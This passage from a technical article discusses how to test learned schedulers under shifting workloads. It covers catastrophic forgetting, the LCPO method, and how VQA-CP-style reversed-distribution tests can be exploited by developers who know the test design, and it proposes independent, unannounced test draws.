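Zhang and colleagues also compared their system with optimisation methods that plan for assumed future arrivals. In the problems with fixed machines, these methods did much worse than the best simple rule, with penalties of about 58,000 to 70,000 against 33,000 to 35,000. The paper suggests that wrong assumptions about future arrivals were responsible, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a method that optimised only for jobs already present did even worse.

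### Training that continues after deployment

Some schedulers keep updating their weights while in use. This lets them learn a new workload, but can also overwrite what they learned about an old one, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in a simulated web service. If a request takes too long, the service can send a duplicate to another server, and the policy sets how long to wait before sending it. Duplicates help when servers are quiet but cause congestion when they are busy, so the best waiting time depends on the workload. The score is the 95th percentile of request completion time.

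Hamadanian and colleagues cycled through three workloads and compared a single network with a separate network for each. When each workload lasted about as long as a network needs to learn it, the separate networks did significantly better, even if the single network received the arrival rate and job sizes as inputs. When the workloads switched a thousand times faster, the single network with these inputs did as well as the separate networks. This is because, with slow switching, the single network receives only a narrow range of inputs for a long time and has little chance to learn how its decisions should depend on them. A rate input therefore helps only if the rate varies enough during training.

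The set of networks relied on a program to recognise the current workload, and still worked well when that program was wrong 10% of the time. On a real workload that changed slowly over a day, the set did 22% better than a single network on average, and up to twice as well.

Storing old experience and training on it again was less reliable. With a large store, the network learned a rare new workload slowly because the new experience made up a small share of the data. With a small store, it forgot old workloads. A combination of the two learned the rare workload well but forgot it after a long absence. If a scheduler keeps training, its swap test result can therefore depend on what it trained on last and for how long. To check for this, an experimenter can train it on workload A, then on B, and score it as soon as A returns.

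In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024) follow this design in a simple maze experiment. They let an agent learn a short path through the centre of a grid, then put a trap there for 12,000 rounds of training. When they removed the trap, the agent needed about 2,000 rounds to recover, even though it could always observe whether the trap was there. Their method, LCPO, limits how much new training can change the network's decisions on stored examples from different conditions. An agent trained with LCPO recovered almost immediately.

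They also tested LCPO on the web-service problem. The table gives the 95th-percentile completion time, where lower is better, with 95% ranges for ordinary training.

| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO, three settings | 1,048 to 1,076 | 586 to 617 |
| Ordinary continued training | 1,716 ± 710 | 604 ± 109 |
| Best policy trained in advance on all conditions | 984 | 509 |

On the first workload, LCPO came within 7% to 9% of the policy trained in advance. Ordinary training was 74% worse than that policy on average, but its scores varied so widely that their range included LCPO's. On the second workload, there was no clear difference between LCPO and ordinary training.

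These scores exclude an initial period in which the agents could explore without penalty. That exclusion is reasonable for measuring long-term performance, but in a swap test it could hide the whole effect. If the first 200 arrivals after a change didn't count, the policy that starts with counts of 8 and 2 would often show no loss.

### When the developer knows the test

A developer who knows that the test will reverse an 80/20 mix can build a policy for the reversal. Something like this happened in visual question answering, where a network answers questions about pictures. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced a benchmark, VQA-CP, to test whether networks used the picture or just gave the most common answer to each type of question. The common answers differ between training and test. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport"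 questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) illustrates the idea with bananas that are 80% yellow in training and 20% yellow in the test, which is much like reversing a class mix.

One leading network scored 59.7% on the ordinary version of VQA and 36.3% on VQA-CP, after separate training for each. On VQA-CP's yes/no questions it scored 41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so harder questions alone can't explain the drop.

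Later methods scored much higher, but Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that most of them exploited knowledge of how the test was built. To show how easy this was, they wrote a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favoring answers that were rarer in training. It got 83% on the yes/no test questions, more than any published method in their comparison. On held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set, it got 55%, while guessing in line with those frequencies got 70%.

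The usual check for such tricks failed because researchers retrained their networks on a more balanced dataset before measuring ordinary performance. After retraining, the inverted guesser scored 64% on yes/no questions and the normal guesser 66%. Teney and colleagues also criticised the common practice of choosing between versions of a network by their test scores, which can favour a version that exploits the reversal even if nobody intended it.

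Schedulers can have the same problem. In the one-server example, a developer who trains at 80% and expects a test at 20% can submit a policy that accepts every job, which has no mismatch loss on the reversed mix. A more sophisticated policy could consider only these two mixes and choose whichever fits the arrivals better. Even if it starts with odds of a thousand to one in favor of 80%, it needs only about eight arrivals at 20% to switch, because each low-value job shifts the odds by a factor of four. The policy therefore appears to adapt very quickly on the reversed mix, but it fails at a true share of 40%. Low-value jobs are still the majority there, so it settles on 20% and accepts them when it should refuse them.

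The table shows mismatch losses for these policies, after any estimates have settled.

| Policy | 80% high-value | 40% high-value | 20% high-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses low-value jobs | 0 | 0 | 0.076 |
| Accepts everything | 0.113 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Chooses between 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Counts arrivals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing the same weights on the training mix exposes the policy that accepts everything. Detecting the policy that chooses between known answers for two mixes requires a mix the developer didn't plan for. Of the three tests, only the one at 40% can distinguish that policy from one that actually counts, although the earlier test at 40% could not detect a policy that always refuses.

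Varied tests had a similar effect in visual question answering. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built nine test sets, each aimed at a different misleading pattern, such as a link between an object in the picture and the answer. One method that did well on VQA-CP improved on its underlying network in only a few of the nine. Si and colleagues kept the natural training distribution and tested on its rare cases, rather than reversing the frequencies. To test a scheduler, one could similarly set aside the days in a job log when the mix was unusual. Si and colleagues also argue that researchers should choose between versions of a network using only data that resembles the training data.

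The safest way to test a scheduler is to have someone other than the developer draw the test arrivals after the weights and the method of adaptation are fixed. These arrivals should include the training mix, several unannounced mixes on both sides of any known crossing point, and changes in rate and timing. If the developer sees the results and revises the policy, the next test needs new draws.
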